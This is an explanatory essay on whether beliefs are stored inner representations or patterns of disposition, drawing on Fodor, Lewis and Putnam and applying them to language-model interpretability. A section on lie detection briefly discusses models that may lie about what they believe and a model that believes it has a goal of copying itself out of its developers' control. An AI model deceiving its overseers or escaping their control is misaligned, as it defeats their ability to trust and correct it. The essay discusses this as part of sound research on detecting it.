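# Inner states or whole patterns of behaviour: what makes it true that a system has a belief or an intention

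## What is being asked when we ask what a system believes

Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at something that can be true or false. A person may believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or intend to be indoors when it does. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about what makes it true that a person or an animal has a particular attitude. Some think it is an identifiable state inside the head that records the relevant content. Others think it is how the whole creature tends to act, infer and respond, whatever internal mechanism is responsible. The disagreement has recently become practical because researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, a program trained to predict text, and want to learn from those numbers what the model takes to be true.

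An ordinary case shows what there is to disagree about. Mara believes that the corner shop shuts at six. If a neighbour asks when it closes, she says six. If she runs out of milk at half past five, she puts on her coat to go and buy some, but if she runs out at half past six, she drinks her tea black. She concludes that her son can't stop there after football practice, because it ends at a quarter past six. If she saw customers at the till at eight, she would feel surprised, whether or not she showed it. Reading the sign on the door last spring also left a lasting change in her brain, without which she would have to guess when the shop shuts.

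Most of what is true of Mara here consists of dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise. Salt is soluble even when it is dry, and Mara has her dispositions even if she never walks past the shop at eight. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) gives a similar list for someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. It includes behaviour (going to the fridge when one wants a beer), experience (surprise at finding none) and thought (readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house). The change that the sign left in Mara's brain, by contrast, is an inner state, which is a physical or computational condition of some part of a system.

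The content of an attitude is what it is about, given by the conditions under which it would be true or, for a desire or an intention, satisfied. Mara's belief is true if the shop shuts at six. The shopkeeper may intend that the shop shut at six, and the assistant may hope that it will. People can therefore take different attitudes to the same content, and they will act differently as a result.

Mara believes that the shop shuts at six, even while she is asleep. At half past five, when she has run out of milk, the thought comes to her. She has had a lasting belief all along, and now she also makes a momentary judgment. Philosophers often call the lasting kind of belief "dispositional". The name is slightly unfortunate, since someone who thinks that beliefs are stored records can also say that most records lie idle most of the time. A person's momentary judgments can differ from their lasting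 beliefs. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they did not believe it. He holds that their momentary judgment diverges from their lasting belief, and that the belief itself is in an in-between condition. Similarly, if the shop started closing at seven, Mara might say "seven" whenever anyone asked and still find herself hurrying out at a quarter to six.

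She also believes that the shop is shut at one minute past six, at two minutes past, and so on through the evening, but nobody would expect to find a separate record for each minute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example that anyone who thinks there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Such cases lead to a distinction between explicit and tacit representation. Representation is explicit when a distinct inner item stands for something and the system uses it that way. It is tacit when information or a goal shows in what the system does, although no distinct inner item stands for it.

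### What makes it true, and what shows it

Asking what makes it true that Mara believes the shop shuts at six is different from asking how anyone could tell. A sore throat is evidence of a streptococcal infection, but the infection consists in the presence of a bacterium, and a patient can have the bacterium without the soreness or get the soreness from shouting. Extraversion, by contrast, consists in doing and feeling certain things, such as chatting to strangers on trains and coming home from parties livelier than before, and these are not symptoms of something hidden.

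All sides accept that acting as though something were true is good evidence of believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the issue as whether being disposed, overall, to act that way just is believing it, or is only an outward sign. Mara's dash to the shop is like the sore throat if the disposition is only a sign, and like the chatting if the disposition is the belief itself. The comparison with personality traits comes from philosophers who take the
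 second view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls them superficialists, because they identify beliefs with patterns of dispositions that systems with very different insides could share.

A view about what belief is does not restrict the evidence one may use to find out what someone believes. A superficialist can consult a brain scan if it predicts what Mara will do, and someone who thinks beliefs are stored records usually has only her words and actions to go on. So a method's success does not by itself settle what belief is. Even if a brain scan predicted every one of Mara's errands, the scanned state might be her belief, or it might only be a cause of the pattern that constitutes her belief.

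The same gap appears in work on language models. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) sort the evidence that a model believes something into three kinds: the model's statements and behaviour, researchers' findings about its internals, and how someone instilled the belief, for instance by training. They do not claim that any of these is sufficient alone, and they warn that distinct belief states may produce identical behaviour. A superficialist would qualify that warning, because two models that have behaved identically so far may still have different tendencies, and on the superficialist's view a model's tendencies determine what it believes.

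Different kinds of evidence can also conflict within a single model. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the state that a model reports from the state that shows in how it continues and revises. In the smaller models, telling the model a rate changed only its reports, while showing it a record changed only how it continued. The two were closer in larger models. The reports of Qwen3-32B, for example, also followed a shown record. A researcher who asks a smaller model about its state will therefore classify that state differently from one who watches how the model continues. More data of either kind will not settle which classification tracks belief, because that requires a view about what belief is.

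### Two senses of "fix"

The claim that inner states fix a system's beliefs can be close to a truism or highly contentious, depending on how one takes it.

In the weak sense, the claim is about the total physical state of a system and its surroundings. Together these settle how Mara would behave in any given situation, so far as anything does. The philosopher David Lewis built a thought experiment on this idea in 1974, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) takes the experiment as a model for research on AI. In it, we know every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing yet about his mind, and we have to "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Someone who identifies beliefs with dispositions can readily accept this set-up, because if the physical facts settle Karl's dispositions, they settle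 his beliefs too.

The surroundings belong in the formula because content may depend on them. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that a person's word "water" refers to H₂O, while the same word used by a twin on a planet whose oceans are filled with a different but similar-looking liquid refers to that liquid. Likewise, Mara's belief is about the shop on her own corner. A perfect duplicate of Mara in a duplicate town would have a belief about a different shop, and one belief could be true and the other false. Some philosophers would add history too, because they think what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning shaped it to keep track of.

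In the strong sense, some identifiable part of Mara makes it true, by itself, that she believes the shop shuts at six. A picture on a screen illustrates the difference. One patch of pixels can determine whether the picture has a red dot in the top left corner, but whether the picture is symmetrical depends on all the pixels together. The dispute is over whether belief is more like the dot or more like the symmetry.

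Hardly anyone thinks that a piece of brain, taken by itself, could believe anything. Even those who hold that beliefs are stored records require that a record be available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. A sentence in Mara's head that was never used would not count. But they hold that, with ordinary memory and reasoning in place, the presence of a particular item makes the difference between Mara's believing that the shop shuts at six and her having no view on the matter. Their opponents deny that a believer must contain any such item.

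Schwitzgebel separates an empirical disagreement about belief from a philosophical one. He doubts that brains store anything as neat as "there's beer in the fridge", and suspects that this picture oversimplifies something far more complicated. But even if brains did store such items, he would still say that a person's dispositions make it true that she believes there is beer in the fridge, and that the stored item only explains why she has those dispositions. Finding the item would tell us how the mind works but would not settle the dispute about the nature of belief.

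### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. It consists of units arranged in layers. In the basic design, each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

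where b is a constant and f might, for instance, replace any negative number with zero. The values that the units take while the network processes an input are its activations, and they change with every input. The connection strengths w₁ to wₙ are its weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay put while people use the model.

Engineers train a language model by having it predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. It can make a model more polite, or make it consistently say that the sky is green.

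Chalmers suggests that a network's lasting attitudes would lie in its weights and its momentary ones in its activations. This is a useful but loose first approximation. If a user tells a model at the start of a conversation that the shop shuts at six, the model can still use that fact fifty questions later, even though its weights haven't changed. It recovers the information from the earlier text and the activations it computes from that text.

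The activations in one layer form a list of numbers, which may be thousands long. We can treat this list as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. With only three units, a direction might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). We find how far the activations (2, −1, 3) extend along it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. The activations (−1, 4, 0.5) give −0.2, so they hardly extend along this direction.

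Researchers can read such a number, and they can also change it while the model runs and see how the output changes. Chalmers describes a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in which researchers found a direction that seemed to correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge. Text about the bridge and pictures of it increased the activity along that direction, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude's responses kept coming back to the bridge.

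Researchers work with directions because a concept need not line up with any single unit, though it sometimes may, or come close. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's workings in terms of individual neurons can be as compact as one in terms of the features that researchers extract with special tools.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see. For a network, then, we mostly have the facts that Lewis had to imagine knowing about Karl, but we still have to solve for the rest.

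### Four answers, and what depends on them

According to representationalism, Mara believes that the shop shuts at six because she has an inner representation with that content that plays the right causal role in her thinking and acting. According to functionalism, her belief is whatever state has certain causal relations to inputs such as reading the sign, outputs such as setting off in time, and her other mental states. According to dispositionalism, she believes it because she has enough of the dispositions typical of someone who believes it. According to interpretationism, she believes it if the best rational interpretation of her behaviour assigns her that belief.

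The four camps overlap, and functionalists in particular appear in more than one. The camps also differ in how much they require of a system's internal workings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief on this basis, from dispositionalism and interpretationism, which require the least, to representationalism, which requires the most.

For some purposes, we don't have to decide whether beliefs are inner states or whole patterns of behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, and leaves open whether beliefs require a particular kind of internal state. That question is harder to avoid when we try to learn what a system believes by looking inside it.

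Cooney and colleagues count a model that insists the sky is green as lying only if it still believes otherwise. Fine-tuning might instead have made it sincerely believe that the sky is green, or trained it to repeat the sentence as a reflex. Its words are the same in all three cases, so researchers examine its activations, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as truth from those activations.

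Researchers who look for beliefs or goals inside a system need to find more than which concepts are active. As Chalmers points out, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents *kill humans* and in one that represents *don't kill humans*, and believing that a war has begun is very different from having war as a goal. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes one of the more impressive recent tools, a method from Anthropic that uses a model's activations to identify the concepts the model is poised to put into words. Even an accurate list of those concepts doesn't show what the model believes or what it is trying to bring about.

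If representationalism is right, there is a definite inner item to look for, but on the other views there may be none. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind lean towards interpretationism in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). They hold that an explicit representation is perhaps sufficient for a belief but not necessary, and that a system well described as having beliefs might have no easily accessible inner counterpart to them. A detector built to find such counterparts would find nothing in that system, and its operators could wrongly conclude that the beliefs were absent.

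Safety researchers would most like to show that a model lacks certain beliefs. Cooney and colleagues give the example of showing that there is less than a 5 per cent probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developers' control, and they conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. Better instruments would help on any theory of belief, but what we would need from them depends on the theory. If a belief is a distinct item, a thorough enough search of the model could in principle rule it out. If it is a pattern of dispositions, ruling it out means knowing what the model would do across a great many untested situations. The model's weights and inputs together determine what it would do, but finding out may require running it through those situations one by one.

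## The view that a belief is a stored inner representation

According to representationalists, Mara believes the corner shop shuts at six because something in her head means that the shop shuts at six and functions as a belief. The most influential version comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1975 that people think in an inner language. This language of thought, or Mentalese, consists of symbols in the brain that nobody hears or reads, and it is distinct from English and every other language people speak. The symbols combine into sentences, whose meaning depends on which symbols they contain and how they are arranged.

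### The belief box

According to Fodor's analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets it out, a thinker X believes that p exactly when X stands in a certain relation B to some inner symbol S that means that p. Wanting involves a different relation, D, and intending involves another. If the shopkeeper intends that the shop shut at six, he and Mara have symbols with the same meaning but stand in different relations to them.

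Philosophers usually picture these relations as boxes. A sentence in Mara's "belief box" is one she believes, and a sentence in her "desire box" is one she wants to be true. Being in a box means playing a certain causal role, not being in a certain place in the brain. Suppose Mara's belief box holds sentences meaning that it is half past five, that the shop shuts at six, and that she can get milk if she leaves now. Her desire box holds a sentence meaning that she has milk. Together, these sentences cause her to leave for the shop. In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Pautz gives the general condition that sentences belong in the two boxes if they typically combine to cause the actions that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. If the sentence about closing time moved from Mara's belief box to her desire box, she might ask the shopkeeper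 to shut at six.

The theory also needs to explain how one thought can lead sensibly to another. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, describe a simple machine that writes on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes "P". It writes "A" when it finds "A&B", and "A or B" when it finds "(A or B)&(C or D)". The machine responds only to the shape of the expression, not to what the letters mean. Yet if the original expression is true, so is the one it writes. Fodor thought this explained how a physical object could reason. Matter can respond to the shapes of symbols, and the rules can be chosen so that the results also make sense given what the symbols mean.

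Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this machine with a small network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites another labelled "A". The network draws the same inference, but the "A" node is not part of the "A&B" node. The labels are for our convenience, and swapping them would not change how the network runs. On the machine's tape, "A" is literally part of "A&B", and the machine behaves as it does because of that part. A language of thought requires representations whose parts affect processing in this way.

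### Why suppose there is an inner language?

The argument from productivity starts from the number of thoughts a person could have. You can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, and so on until your patience or memory runs out. A finite brain can't hold a separate item for each of these thoughts, but it can hold a stock of symbols and some rules for combining them. With just 1,100 items, a thousand names and a hundred verbs, you can form a hundred million sentences like "a loves b" or "a owes b money". The argument's weak point is that nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts, so an opponent can refuse to accept that the capacity is unlimited.

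The argument from systematicity does not need that assumption. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. By contrast, a tourist who memorises the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" from a phrase book may have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Inference is systematic too. People who can infer "P" from "P and Q and R" can also infer "P" from "P and Q", as we would expect if a single operation handles both.

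Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed these arguments at neural networks. Language models are neural networks and easily handle both sentences about John and the girl, but this doesn't refute the arguments, which are compatible with some networks being systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection is that one could just as well build a network that can represent John's loving the girl but not the reverse, so being a network doesn't explain why every mind we meet is systematic. Defenders of networks, including Chalmers, replied that a pattern of activity can encode a sentence's structure without containing its words as separate parts, and that a network can compute with structure encoded this way. If they are right, systematicity gives us reason to believe that representations are structured, but not that they contain separate words as a written sentence does.

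Recent defenders of the language of thought require less of it than Fodor did. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum accept that minds also use images, maps and other formats. They identify a language of thought by a cluster of features, including separable parts, logical operators such as "not" and "if", and a subject–predicate form, and they suspect that none of them is essential. They treat productivity and systematicity as good evidence for a language of thought but not as part of its definition.

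All this concerns which thoughts a person can have, but Mara can have the thought that the shop shuts at nine without believing it. To show that a belief is a stored representation, representationalists therefore appeal to what beliefs do.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, point out that a glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Likewise, Mara was disposed all afternoon to hurry out if she ran short of milk, but something had to happen at half past five to get her moving. The representationalist can say that finding the carton empty activated a stored representation, which combined with her desire for milk. Inference needs causes too. When she worked out that her son couldn't stop at the shop after football, her beliefs about when the shop closed and when practice ended had to combine to produce a new one.

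A dispositionalist can answer that some underlying condition of Mara's brain is the cause. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask what kind of condition. They think there is no hope of matching each belief to a type of neural state, which leaves psychological states, and the available candidates are representations. Schwitzgebel could accept such representations and still say that they only explain the dispositions in which the belief consists. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations explain what beliefs do, then beliefs are relations to representations. They would treat personality traits the same way if psychologists found mental structures behind them. So the argument will persuade those who think of belief as chemists think of water, as something whose nature is whatever accounts for its behaviour, but it is less likely to persuade those who think that believing is like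 being extraverted and that extraversion is a matter of how one acts and feels.

### Letting psychology say what believing is

Fodor said little about what it takes for a sentence to be in the belief box. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the belief relation is whatever relation obeys the laws that psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. They call this view psychofunctionalism, to distinguish it from functionalism that draws the role of belief from common sense. Some of the laws they propose go beyond common sense. They think, for instance, that people acquire beliefs automatically, that evidence against a belief is painful, and that people relieve the pain in the easiest way, which need not be the most rational.

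Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main example is an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants spent a long time on a pointless task, turning knobs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. When everyone later rated the task, those paid $1 said they had liked it more than those paid $20 did, though one might expect the reverse. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by a clash of beliefs. Someone who has lied for $20 has an excuse, but someone who has lied for $1 has to reconcile the lie with the belief that they are a decent person. They can do so by coming to believe that the task was fun, in which case what they said was hardly a lie.

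This reasoning seems to go on outside awareness. In related studies, people rank items such as records, choose between two they ranked about equally, and then rank everything again. They now rank the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. People with amnesia who cannot form new conscious memories show the same shift, so they can hardly be trying to be consistent with a ranking they remember.

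A 2012 study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues found something closer to Fodor's machine. Participants saw a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the experimenters then flashed a "3" too briefly for them to notice, participants responded faster to an "8". Flashing an "8" did not make them faster with a "3". If the sentence had only linked the two numbers in people's minds, the link should have worked in both directions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind applies a rule to anything of the form "if P then Q" together with "P".

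The two lines of evidence support different parts of the theory. The payment experiment suggests that beliefs affect one another in lawlike ways, but its result would be the same if beliefs had no sentence-like structure. The number experiment is about structure, but it concerns a sentence that people have only just read, whereas Mara learned about the shop last spring. The case for stored sentences combines such findings, and it is only as strong as the assumption that a single kind of state underlies them all.

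### Beliefs that nobody has stored

People seem to have beliefs that they have never stored as sentences in their heads. For example, you believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. Daniel Dennett, who came up with the example, guessed that this had never occurred to his readers before, and it seems unlikely that they already had a sentence about it stored. The same goes for Mara's belief that the shop is shut at 7.43.

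Fodor replied that his theory was only about core cases, in which an attitude plays a part in a person's reasoning or action. If you have never considered whether there are elephants on Jupiter, your belief that there are none has played no such part, and it needs no inner sentence. Once you consider the question and make up your mind, there has to be one. He said something similar about rules and goals that a system follows without consulting them.

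Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish what a person has stored from what the person could derive from it, and hold that, strictly speaking, we believe only what we have stored. Somebody who has stored that there are eight planets can infer that there are fewer than 127. The inference takes time, so other things being equal they should be slower to agree that there are fewer than 127 planets than that there are eight. This prediction applies only to comparisons between similar tasks, since it may take longer to recall an old password than to judge that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush. People also can't infer claims they lack the concepts to understand, such as that the number of planets is −i²e⁰√64, which equals eight.

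This answer conflicts with ordinary speech. We would normally say that Mara believes the shop is shut at 7.43, and she would be puzzled to hear that she had no such belief until somebody asked. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that their view fits badly with everyday talk about belief, but they think the fault lies with everyday talk. One could try to reduce the conflict by counting whatever follows from a person's stored beliefs as believed too, but then anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. The rule would have to cover only what follows *easily*, and that depends on how well the person reasons as well as on which beliefs are stored.

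The store may also be divided. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, finds it unclear how literally representationalists mean it when they say beliefs are stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mean it as literally as one would of a computer, but they think beliefs are stored in separate fragments. David Lewis once noticed that he had believed a street and a nearby railway were parallel, while also believing that one ran north–south and the other east–west. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, he had kept these beliefs in different fragments and had not brought them together. Schwitzgebel counts it against representationalism that some people sincerely say the races are equal but act otherwise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such people believe both that the races are equal and that they aren't, and that speech draws on the first belief while quick,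 unreflective behaviour draws on the second.

### How a symbol gets its meaning

So far we have assumed that there is a symbol that means the shop shuts at six. But a pattern of neural firing doesn't look like a shop, and nobody has decided what it stands for, so something else must give it its content.

Causal accounts start from the idea that a symbol means sheep if sheep trigger it. But a goat can trigger it too, as when a farmer sees one in the fog and takes it for a sheep. If the symbol means whatever triggers it, then it means *sheep or goat in fog*, and the farmer has made no mistake. Fodor's solution was that goats in fog trigger the symbol only because sheep do, whereas sheep would still trigger it even if goats never did.

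Teleological accounts explain what a state represents by what the state is for. A frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark thing flits past. Its visual system works this way because this helped its ancestors catch flies, so the account can treat a frog's snap at a pellet as a mistake. But it leaves open exactly what the frog represents. In the ponds where frogs evolved, flies, food and small dark moving things mostly went together, so natural selection did not distinguish between them.

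On structural accounts, a representation resembles what it stands for in the way a map does. The dots on a map of a town are spaced like the buildings, and psychologists think that rats find their way using something similar in their brains. But the same arrangement of dots may fit another town equally well, so something besides resemblance must determine which town the map represents.

*Meaning and mental representation* (Cummins, 1988) also discusses functional-role accounts, on which a symbol gets its content at least partly from its causal and inferential relations to a thinker's other states. None of the proposals is generally accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even the best developed have serious problems that nobody knows how to solve.

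Any account that allows for mistakes has to let a symbol keep its meaning when it is used wrongly. Pautz uses this against Fodor. Pautz's example is an early human without language who gets cheese for pressing a button when two chips differ in colour and a shock for pressing it when they match. After several successful trials with a red chip and a green one, something goes wrong in the brain, and the belief box now contains sentences meaning that the colours are the same and that pressing when they are the same brings cheese. The two errors cancel out, so the person presses the button as before. The chips look as different as ever, and Pautz stipulates that the person's other tendencies are unchanged too. On Fodor's account, the person now believes that red and green look the same. Pautz finds this incredible and thinks that the same belief has a new physical basis. Fodorians could make it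 harder for a sentence to count as being in the box, but Pautz argues that the person would then have lost the belief altogether, which is no more credible. A Fodorian might question whether the symbol for "same" would still mean *same* if it took over the role of the symbol for "different" so perfectly. But that reply makes meaning depend on the symbol's current role, and Fodor wanted meaning to survive temporary changes of role.

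### Twin Earth and Swampman

In Putnam's thought experiment about water, Twin Earth is a planet where a liquid called XYZ takes the place of H₂O. Suppose it is 1750 and nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and his twin on Twin Earth is the same as him in every internal respect. (Human bodies are largely water, so the match can't be exact, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Both men say "There's water in that glass." If the glass contains H₂O, what Oscar says is true. If someone has secretly filled it with XYZ, what he says is false, although it looks like water. His twin's statement is true if the glass contains XYZ and false if it contains H₂O. The two statements therefore have different truth conditions, and if the men's beliefs match their words, the beliefs also differ in content, even though the men are the same inside.

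Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words, and other philosophers extended it to beliefs. The conclusion does not depend on chemistry. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, considers a duplicate of himself who says "Eisenhower played golf". Stich nearly shook Eisenhower's hand in 1956, but intuitively the duplicate's belief isn't about Eisenhower.

Some philosophers respond that the twins must have something in common, since both reach for the glass when they are thirsty. In the 1980s Fodor suggested that they share a "narrow" content, which we can think of as a function from surroundings to truth conditions. It yields a belief about H₂O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth. But the function isn't true or false until we specify the surroundings.

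Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, from 1987, raises the same problem about a system's past. Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy greets Davidson's friends by name, goes to his house and appears to carry on with his philosophy. Davidson denied that the copy recognises his friends, because it has never met them. He also doubted that it has any thoughts, since it never learned its words by dealing with the things they stand for.

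Teleological accounts lead to much the same conclusion, at least at first, because nothing in Swampman's brain has evolved or learned to do anything. Many people find this hard to accept, since Swampman could do Davidson's job. Fodor's causal account makes it easier to credit Swampman with beliefs, because what matters is what would trigger a symbol and why, rather than what has triggered it in the past. Sheep would trigger Swampman's symbol for sheep just as they would have triggered Davidson's. Surroundings still matter on this account, but history matters much less.

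On most of these accounts, then, Mara's brain alone does not make it true that she believes the shop shuts at six. A researcher who found the symbol that sends her out for milk would still need to know something about her surroundings or her past to say which shop it is about.

Even if a belief's content depends on the outside world, it doesn't follow that belief belongs to the whole pattern of a person's psychology. Davidson compared the meaning of a thought to sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp could have left the skin in exactly the same condition. Sunburn therefore depends on something outside the body, but a person can be sunburnt on the nose and nowhere else. Similarly, Twin Earth changes Oscar's surroundings while leaving everything else in his mind as it was, so it can't show that his belief about water requires him to have other beliefs. Functional-role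 accounts, however, do make a symbol's content depend on other symbols in the mind. Fodor accepted that content depends on the outside world, but he and Ernest Lepore argued at length against making it depend on a person's other beliefs.

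## The view that a belief is whatever state plays a certain role

For Fodor, a sentence in the head is a belief only if it plays the right causal role in a person's thinking and acting. Functionalists keep this causal requirement but don't assume that beliefs are sentences in the head. Any state of Mara's can be her belief that the shop shuts at six if it does what such a belief does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains that, on this view, a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in the system it belongs to, whatever it is made of.

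The hard part is describing what a belief does without mentioning other mental states. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists tried to translate statements about the mind into statements about behaviour, so that believing it will rain might be a tendency to take an umbrella. But in the encyclopedia's example, Gene expects rain and leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. To repair the translation, we have to mention what Gene wants, but what he wants affects his behaviour only in combination with what he believes. We therefore seem unable to define either belief or desire without first defining the other.

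### Defining two states at once

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, answered this problem with a detective story. A detective in a country house explains a murder by describing what X, Y and Z did. X was once the victim's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody in the room has heard these names before, but everyone understands them, because X is whoever did the things that X does in the story. The detective could as well have begun "There are three people such that…". If it turns out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all this, and that no other three people did, the listeners must conclude that Plum is X.

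Lewis treats everyday psychology as if it were such a story, with mental words in place of the unfamiliar names. A toy version for Mara might have four sentences:

1. A sign reading "Shuts at six", in front of her open eyes in good light, tends to cause the belief that the shop shuts at six.
2. An empty milk carton in her hand tends to cause the desire for milk.
3. The belief and the desire together tend to make her set off for the shop if the clock shows half past five, and stay at home if it shows half past six.
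4. Drinking a glass of milk tends to end the desire but not the belief.

We can join these into one long sentence, T(b, d), where b names the belief and d the desire. We already understand everything else in it, such as signs, cartons, clocks and causing. If we now replace the two names with variables, we get

∃x∃y T(x, y).

In words, there are two states, x and y, such that the sign tends to cause x, the empty carton tends to cause y, the two together send Mara out at half past five but not at half past six, and milk ends y but not x. Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who introduced the technique. It contains no mental words. Following the form that Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, gives for pain, we can then define both states:

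Mara believes that the shop shuts at six if and only if ∃x∃y (T(x, y) and Mara is in x).

Mara wants milk if and only if ∃x∃y (T(x, y) and Mara is in y).

Each definition needs both variables, because x counts as the belief partly by combining with y, the desire, to send Mara to the shop, and the same holds for y. The definitions are not circular, because neither "believes" nor "wants" appears on the right-hand side. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, calls such a definition a package deal. It follows, as he had noted in 1972, that if one mental term fails to refer, they all do. For example, if nothing in Mara came close to doing what y does, then nothing in her would be x either.

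The toy theory is much too small. An engineer could satisfy it with a camera, a carton sensor and a motor, just as Block imagines satisfying a toy theory of pain with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch". A serious theory would need many more sentences. It would also need to keep words such as "sign" and "carton". If we replaced those with variables too, only a pattern of causes and effects would remain, and Block argues that a rich enough hobbyist could manipulate the economy of Bolivia so that it had the same pattern as a person.

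The theory also could not have a separate clause for each of the endless things a person might believe. Lewis therefore treats belief as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in degrees relates objects to numbers. The clauses can then be general. For example, people tend to do what they believe will bring about what they want.

### The role and the state that fills it

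Suppose neuroscientists discover that a certain pattern of connections in Mara's brain, N, does everything that x does. Lewis would then argue as follows:

The belief that the shop shuts at six = the state that fills the x role.

N = the state that fills the x role.

Therefore, the belief that the shop shuts at six = N.

The first premise comes from the meaning of the word "belief" and the second from neuroscience. Once we have both, we can deduce the identification, just as we can deduce that Plum is X.

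This view partly agrees with each side of the dispute about inner states. Mara's belief is a state in her head, and it helps cause her to go out. But N is the belief only because of what it does among her other states. Similarly, the captain of a football team is a particular player, but you couldn't tell that she was the captain by examining her alone, because being captain depends on her role in the team. If N had never done anything in Mara or anybody else except cause hiccups, it would not have been a belief about a shop.

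Functionalists disagree about whether to call N itself the belief. Realiser functionalists say the belief is the state that fills the role, while role functionalists say it is the more abstract property of having some state that fills it. Role functionalists can say that Mara literally shares a belief with a creature whose insides are different, but they have more trouble explaining how beliefs cause anything, since N seems to be what moves Mara's legs. Lewis compares the abstract property to being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, which is not what cooks the meat. He accepts that all believers share such a property and denies only that it is the belief. He thinks the dispute is superficial, and writes that he has no idea whether he is a functionalist.

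On either version, different physical states can fill the same role, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime gets a Coke, while a nickel gets nothing and moves the machine into its second state. In the second state, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. The two states could be positions of a lever or charges in a circuit. All that matters is how they lead to each other and to the drinks. If beliefs are like this, believers need not all share any kind of brain cell or other physical ingredient.

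But Lewis warns against finding differences too easily. Two calculators of the same design might differ only in the setting of a switch, so that one stores the number it carries in register A and the other in register B. It would be better to say that the selected register holds seventeen in both machines than to say that different states fill the role of carrying seventeen. Before deciding that two brains or two networks store a belief in different ways, we should check whether a slightly more abstract description fits them both.

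### Common sense or science?

Functionalists disagree about where the description of the role should come from. Lewis takes it from common sense. He would collect the platitudes about perception, belief, desire and action that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Psychofunctionalists such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take it from scientific psychology.

The two approaches can differ on whether a creature has beliefs. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and find them no stranger than some of our neighbours. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that humans rely on memory where Martians rely on computation, and that one species reasons from many axioms with few rules while the other uses few axioms and many rules. Martians fit the platitudes as well as we do, so a commonsense functionalist will say that they have beliefs. A psychofunctionalist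 who takes the role from human psychology has to say that they don't, which Block thinks would be crude chauvinism.

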